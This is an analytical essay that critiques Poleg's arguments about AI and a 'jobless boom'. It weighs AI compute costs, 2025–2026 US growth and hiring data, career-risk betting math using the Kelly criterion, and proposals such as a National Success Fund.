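A physicist who charges $50 an hour would cost $400 for the same calculation. The price of AI would have to rise more than 130-fold before hiring the physicist saved money. Even if electricity accounted for the whole price of the AI calculation, a tenfold rise in electricity costs would raise it only from $3 to $30. The physicist might still have plenty to do, because someone has to decide what is worth calculating. But at these prices, AI capacity would not be too scarce to use for the calculation itself.

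List prices can understate scarcity when companies ration access instead of charging more. Poleg reports that the two models he used in 2025 were rationed this way, and a customer who has hit a usage limit can't buy more at the listed price. Slower hardware progress supports his argument better. Thompson and colleagues show that annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. The graphics chips that run AI have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits.

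Better algorithms counteract the scarcity of compute. Thompson and colleagues cite estimates that, between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. These figures are for training a model, but the wage ceiling depends on the cost of running it. Similar progress in running models would reduce q, the compute per task, and lower the ceiling.

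AI was still far more expensive than people for many tasks in late 2025, according to Thompson and colleagues. They cite computer vision research which found that people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. So cost protects some jobs, but for a different reason from the one Poleg gives. People keep those tasks because AI is inefficient at them, and that protection weakens as AI improves.

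### Growth without hiring

Poleg's evidence for a jobless boom begins with 2025, when he says the American economy grew by 2.7% while employment barely rose. The 2.7% comes from Saraiva and Curran's (2026) Bloomberg article *Unprecedented ‘Jobless Boom’ Tests Limits of U.S. Economic Expansion*, which gave it as a forecast shortly before the official figure was due. Growth turned out lower. Advisor Perspectives (2026) put it at 2.2% over the year to the end of 2025, and Fox Business reported a later estimate of about 2.1% in *US economy grew at 0.5% in fourth quarter*.

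He is right about employment. According to *Top analyst warns the economy is figuring out how to grow* (Ma, 2026), the economy added only 181,000 jobs in 2025. That is a rise of 0.1%, and among the years since the 1940s when employment grew, only 2003 was weaker. Output per worker rose by about 2%, a respectable rate, but one the United States often reached before generative AI existed. Hiring was much more unusual than productivity that year, which counts against Poleg's claim that the "production function itself has changed".

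For his other evidence, Poleg compares Google with Anthropic. He writes that Google needed 2,500 employees to produce $1 billion in annual revenue in 2004, while Anthropic had the same number and annualized revenue of $14 billion in early 2026. But Google (2005) reported revenue of $3.19 billion for 2004 and 3,021 employees at the end of the year, or about 950 employees per $1 billion. Poleg may have mistaken a quarter's revenue for a year's, since Google's revenue in the last three months of 2004 was $1.03 billion.

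Annualizing that quarter, as Poleg does for Anthropic, gives Google about $1.4 million per employee. Anthropic's figure is $5.6 million, about four times as much instead of fourteen. Consumer prices have risen by roughly 70% since 2004, so after inflation Anthropic's figure is less than two and a half times Google's. Anthropic also pays other companies for much of its computing, and their employees aren't counted in its headcount.

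The gap between growth and hiring persisted in 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) estimates that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. But PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that payrolls fell by 6,000 in November and that revisions removed 78,000 jobs from the previous two months. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) puts average job growth this year at 71,000 a month, which is better than 15,000 a month in 2025 but still weak.

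Yet unemployment was only 4.0% in November. Lower immigration helps explain why unemployment is low despite so little hiring. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. The November rate makes the labor market look slightly better than it is, because the labor force shrank by 178,000 that month. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *The Employment Situation* (2026) that the share of adults with jobs had changed little on net between January and October.

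A shortage of workers can't be the whole explanation, because employers competing for scarce workers should be raising pay faster. Wage growth was slowing in early 2026, which Saraiva and Curran attribute to workers' loss of bargaining power. So demand for labor seems weak too, and AI is only one possible reason. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics cites earlier overhiring and uncertainty about government policy as well as technology. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the latest weakness to high interest rates and inflation. The government also cut its payrolls by 153,000 in October 2025 alone, and without those cuts, job growth for the year would have been nearly twice as high.

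AI can also produce a boom without replacing anyone. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, attributed the growth to AI investment and consumer spending. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not the chatbots it will run ever take over a job.

AI's estimated effect on the whole economy is still small. Bank of America thinks AI is raising productivity by 0.1% a year, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Nobody knows anything’ and ‘this time is different’*. The bank estimates that AI could add at most 0.66% at today's prices. It assumes that AI can transform about 20% of tasks, that automating 23% of those is worth the cost, that doing so saves 27% of the labor cost, and that labor makes up about half of all costs. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu reached the same 0.66% from nearly identical figures in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024),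 but as a gain in total factor productivity over ten years. Those inputs reflect what AI could do around 2023, so the ceiling is probably out of date.

Even if all of the 0.1% were lost jobs, the United States would lose about 160,000 of its 164 million jobs a year, or 14,000 a month. In the years just before the pandemic, it typically added more than 150,000 jobs a month, so AI would account for only about a tenth of the shortfall in 2025. The effect could grow quickly, though. In March 2026 Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, but a median productivity gain of 30% in customer support and software, where companies were using AI most.

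## His advice to workers and firms, and whether it holds up

Poleg believes nobody can tell beforehand which work will pay, so he advises people and companies to try many things cheaply, expect most to fail and put more into the few that succeed.

### A performer's career

In *All Business Is Show Business*, a newsletter from August 2025, Poleg writes that "the predictable career path is dead". He thinks careers now resemble those of performers, who experiment constantly, never know what will succeed and have to reinvent themselves every few years. Employers increasingly distrust online interviews because AI helps candidates cheat, so he suggests that job-seekers write, launch small projects and talk publicly about what they know. This advice is sensible even for someone who doubts the rest of his theory, because an app that attracts no users can still show an employer that its maker can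 code.

*The Great Micro Moderation*, by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Fatih Guvenen and their co-authors, uses administrative earnings records and finds that the volatility of individual earnings in the United States has fallen since about 1980. If careers had become as unpredictable as Poleg suggests, earnings should have become more volatile. Most of the shift toward intangible assets took place over the same decades, so if software and brands made ordinary careers as unpredictable as hit songs, the effect should have appeared by then.

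Jobs haven't become steadily shorter, either. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median employee had been with their employer for 3.5 years in 2000, 4.6 years in 2014 and 3.9 years in 2024. People can also change employers without reinventing themselves, as a nurse does when moving to another hospital. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers found that the mix of occupations changed more slowly between 1990 and 2017 than in any earlier period since 1880, though they saw signs that change had sped up after 2019.

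Long tenure can also be a bad sign. Gergely Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #145*, attributes rising tenure at large technology companies partly to slower hiring and rising share prices. A programmer who stays because nobody else is hiring has a stable job but not much security. A graduate who never gets a first job has no earnings to fluctuate, so studies of volatility can miss the people AI may be hurting most. The payroll data on young workers suggest careers that are hard to enter but fairly steady once people are in, unlike show business, where getting one part doesn't guarantee another.

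### Four rules and a bet

Pan Macmillan's description of Poleg's forthcoming book lists four rules. The first is to leave slack, so that you can survive a bad stretch and still seize an opportunity. The second is to make asymmetric bets, which lose little if they fail and may gain a great deal if they succeed. The third is to find patterns and stop overanalysing why things happen. The fourth is to stay hungry, because what got you ahead today won't keep you there.

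The rule about patterns is in tension with a warning in *Winning Under Uncertainty*, one of Poleg's newer essays. He criticizes people who saw cheap drones defeat expensive weapons and concluded that their countries needed drone factories. He compares this to watching "Gangnam Style" go viral and paying Hollywood to film more Korean men jumping. These people found a pattern, but their mistake was not asking what caused it. Poleg thinks the cause was how quickly drone makers could change their software and tactics.

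The rule about bets is the most important, and an example shows its appeal and its limits. Suppose a project costs 1 and has a 10% chance of paying 20. The expected gain is 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1, so each attempt doubles the money on average. But the chance of at least one win in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Attempts | Total cost | Expected gain | Chance of at least one win |
|---|---|---|---|
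| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 96% |

If each attempt costs $5,000 and has the same odds of success for everyone, someone with $15,000 in savings can afford three attempts and has a 73% chance of losing everything. Someone with $150,000 can afford thirty, which lowers that chance to 4%.

The Kelly criterion, a formula for choosing the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many repeated bets, gives a more exact answer. The best fraction of savings to risk is

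f = p − (1 − p)/b

where p is the chance of winning and b is the profit per dollar staked. Here p is 0.1 and b is 19, so f is about 5%. A $5,000 project therefore suits someone with about $95,000. Anyone who repeatedly risks more than about 13% of their savings on such bets will tend to get poorer over time, even though each bet has a positive expected gain. A salary changes this calculation, since a person with a steady income can replace a lost stake. But then the stable job that Poleg declares dead is what makes the bets affordable.

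Time limits the number of attempts too. A songwriter who finishes a song every week can make thirty attempts in seven months, but a founder who gives each company three years would need ninety years. In "Winning Under Uncertainty", Poleg offers venture capital, Hollywood, TikTok and quantitative investment funds as models for living with uncertainty. All of them spread their risk over many projects. TikTok does well whichever video becomes popular, but a person who posts there has only their own videos to rely on.

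Poleg writes that he gambled his savings "on a failed startup" and later "made a small fortune in crypto". His own life fits his advice, but readers hear much less from people who lost their savings and had no second bet. He seems to know that money makes such risks easier to take, because he says he wants to leave his children more resources for experimentation.

He goes further in *Thinking Fast and Slopes* (April 2023), where he argues that overestimating unlikely events is optimal in a networked economy. Overestimating may help people who are too timid, or who judge the odds by a past in which nobody could reach a billion customers. But the hypothetical bet breaks even at a 5% chance of winning. An optimist who thinks the chance is 10% when it is really 4% will take a bet that loses, on average, 20 cents on the dollar.

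The odds can also get worse as more people take the advice. Suppose an app store's customers have enough attention for 100 hits a year, each worth 20, and 1,000 developers pay 1 each to compete. Each developer has a 10% chance of a hit and an expected profit of 1. With 2,000 developers, the chance falls to 5% and the expected profit to zero. With 4,000, they lose half their money on average. Poleg's own theory implies something like this. He argues in *Everything Not Forbidden Is Compulsory* (May 2025) that people exploit any new insight until it becomes useless. There is no obvious reason why "make many small bets" should be an exception.

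New projects can create demand as well as compete for it, so the number of hits can grow. Society may also gain from bets that disappoint the people who make them. In *The Talent Portfolio*, Poleg cites a 2004 study by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators captured only 2.2% of the value their innovations created. This is a good reason to help people experiment, but it doesn't justify someone with $15,000 doing so without help.

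### Owning a share

Poleg also advises individuals to own assets. *You Have to Own* (April 2023) opens with a prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that technology will keep shifting power from labor to capital. Poleg expects it to become harder to hold a steady job and save regularly, and he thinks ordinary people will have to invest earlier and in riskier things, as the rich do. He counts as assets some things that people can build without much money, such as intellectual property or a mailing list with an audience.

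Restrepo's model supports the case for ownership, since labor's share of income shrinks toward zero as compute grows. It gives less support to Poleg's preference for risky investments. Hendrik Bessembinder found in *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018) that the best-performing 4% of listed American companies accounted for all of the market's net gain over Treasury bills since 1926. So Poleg is right that a few winners dominate, but an investor can own them through a low-cost fund that holds every listed company. Such a fund usually can't buy a start-up until it lists, and early investors may have taken much of the gain by then. But an ordinary investor who buys earlier usually has to pick a few start-ups and will probably miss the winners.

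The larger difficulty is that a person would need $1.25 million in assets, earning 4% a year, to replace a $50,000 salary. People whose wages are already falling will struggle to save that much.

### Companies that place bets

Companies can follow Poleg's advice more easily because they can make many bets at once. A company that made 100 of the hypothetical bets would lose money only if four or fewer paid off, which has about a 2% chance of happening. In an earlier essay, *Betting the Firm*, Poleg contrasts Ford, which could predict how many more cars extra workers would make, with Google, which couldn't know that letting one engineer tinker with email would lead to Gmail. He expects companies to become more like venture capital funds, which hold minority stakes in hundreds of start-ups. He also regards Google's engineers as bets. He thinks most of them contribute less than their salaries,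 but a few breakthroughs pay for everyone. He concedes that few companies can afford to hire this way.

*It Worked for Nvidia, Could It Work for You?* (July 2025) recommends letting employees choose where, when and how they work. Poleg reasons that a company producing intangible assets may gain a lot from one unusually good hire, so it should search as widely as possible. He limits the advice to companies that want to innovate and grow as Nvidia does. Fortune (2023) confirms that Nvidia let its staff choose between home and the office, but it also reports that Amazon, another of the world's most valuable companies, ordered employees back to the office. Nvidia sold the chips that AI developers needed most, which probably explains more of its $4 trillion valuation than its remote-work policy does. Poleg also believes that copying a hit song's recipe doesn't reproduce the hit, and the same may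 be true of copying Nvidia's.

His advice on AI is better. In *You Don't Need AI* (September 2025), he argues that most companies already waste their employees' intelligence by dividing work into narrow tasks and discouraging people from thinking beyond them. Adding a brilliant AI to the same procedures won't help much, he says, so companies need to redesign the work. He compares AI to electricity, which does nothing for a horse-drawn plough. Factories are a closer comparison. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David described how early electrified factories often replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

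The evidence from 2026 is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Goldman Sachs found large gains in a few uses of AI but no clear gain across the economy. That could be because most companies added AI to unchanged procedures, or because AI is less useful outside those few uses. The companies that spent the most on AI did hire more, but that doesn't settle the matter, because heavy spending doesn't show that a company has reorganized.

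Poleg also underrates what AI can do without a redesign. The customer-support assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied made agents more productive in their existing jobs. A company could reasonably make an asymmetric bet by starting with tools like that and saving the expensive reorganization for work where it has evidence of a larger gain.

### Who pays for the failures?

Poleg recognizes that many people can't afford repeated failure, and "Winning Under Uncertainty" calls for an economy in which more people have the capital and freedom to experiment. One of his ideas, in "The Talent Portfolio", is for investors to buy shares in people's future earnings. For example, an investor might give a musician $50,000 in return for 5% of her income for ten years. The investor would get back $20,000 if she earned $40,000 a year, and $500,000 if she earned $1 million a year. Investors would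 bear the losses, as a film studio does for its staff. However, people who expect to earn the most have the least reason to sell, so investors might end up backing people with weaker prospects and demand a larger share of their income. Poleg himself warns that removing both the floor and the ceiling on talented people's pay could increase inequality.

His main public proposal is a National Success Fund. *It's Time for a National Success Fund* (2023) argues that America should treat innovation as Norway treats oil, by encouraging exploration and putting part of the profits into an independent fund that invests for the long term. He calls every person "a lottery ticket" who might change history, and wants society to produce as many tickets as possible by providing health care, education, housing and basic services that make people comfortable taking risks. His newer *How to Tax AI Profits*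 suggests financing the fund with part of the taxes on capital gains and corporate windfalls, receipts from stock market listings, and levies on data centres or radio spectrum.

Some governments are now considering similar ideas. Fortune (2026) reports that Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Saudi Arabia are among the countries that have begun planning AI-focused sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds). According to the British magazine Prospect, President Trump has talked about AI companies "giving back something to the public".

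Poleg writes that Norway's fund stops the government from using more than 20% of oil revenues, but the rule limits spending to a percentage of the fund's value. Research described by the Economic Research Forum, a network of economists based in Cairo, found that withdrawals of 4% a year did not insulate Norway from oil prices, because the fund grew when oil was expensive and gave the government more to spend. An American fund might have the same problem with AI. If a boom lifted its value from $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, a 4% rule would let the government spend $60 billion instead of $40 billion, and a crash would cut that money just as people lost their jobs.

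Size and timing are bigger obstacles for people who need help now. To pay every American $1,000 a year from 4% withdrawals, the fund would need about $8.5 trillion, and each payment would cover only a fifth of one $5,000 attempt. Norway made the first deposit in its fund in 1996, 27 years after it discovered its large oil field. Dedicating existing taxes to an American fund would also leave less money for current services unless the government raised other taxes or borrowed.

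In "Welcome To The Jobless Boom", Poleg proposes similar funds for cities, outside the current government's control, to pay for education, health care and infrastructure. Cities would find this harder than countries. Phenomenal World (2018) points out that few of them have natural resources or much room to raise taxes, and an AI company can move out of San Francisco, unlike an oil field in Norway. Poleg's essay also proposes making housing easier to build and loosening licensing rules, which would help sooner. If rent falls, someone who takes six months off to start a business needs less money.

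Basic services, such as health insurance that doesn't depend on a job, make failure less damaging, even if they provide no capital for the next attempt. In *The Middle Class Is Dead. Long Live the Long Tail Class*, Poleg accepts that many people won't win and wants cities to help provide them with a "minimum-viable lifestyle". Such support would do more for people without savings than any of his four rules.

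### Taking the messy job

The economist Luis Garicano gives young people different advice in Silicon Continent's *A New Year’s letter to a young person*. He tells them to look at how the tasks in a job fit together. Someone who does one well-defined task, such as filling in tax forms, becomes more productive as AI improves, until AI can do the task unsupervised and the work is worth almost nothing. A "messy" job combines many tasks that affect one another. His example is the head of engineering at a factory, who hires people, chooses machines, negotiates with workers and managers, and must get the plan carried out. AI may do several of those tasks well but still be unable to persuade a reluctant manager on the factory floor.

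Garicano agrees with much of what Poleg says. He expects people to reinvent themselves throughout their lives, and he praises Base44, an AI app builder that Maor Shlomo started with about $15,000 and no employees and sold for $80 million. Base44 was an asymmetric bet that succeeded, but one success doesn't show how often such bets do. The example also shows that variety alone doesn't make a job safe. AI let Shlomo do work that once needed several specialists, so he had no sales, marketing or personnel department. The factory engineer is better protected because her job requires local knowledge and other people's trust.

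Garicano's advice is easier to follow for someone without savings, because a messy job pays a salary while the person learns. But it offers a smaller chance of great wealth, since an engineer who knows one factory well can't serve a thousand of them. Such a job may also be hard to get. Junior lawyers and programmers have traditionally started with the simple tasks that AI does best, and learned the messier work from there. If employers stop paying beginners for simple tasks, they will need another way to train people for the messy ones.
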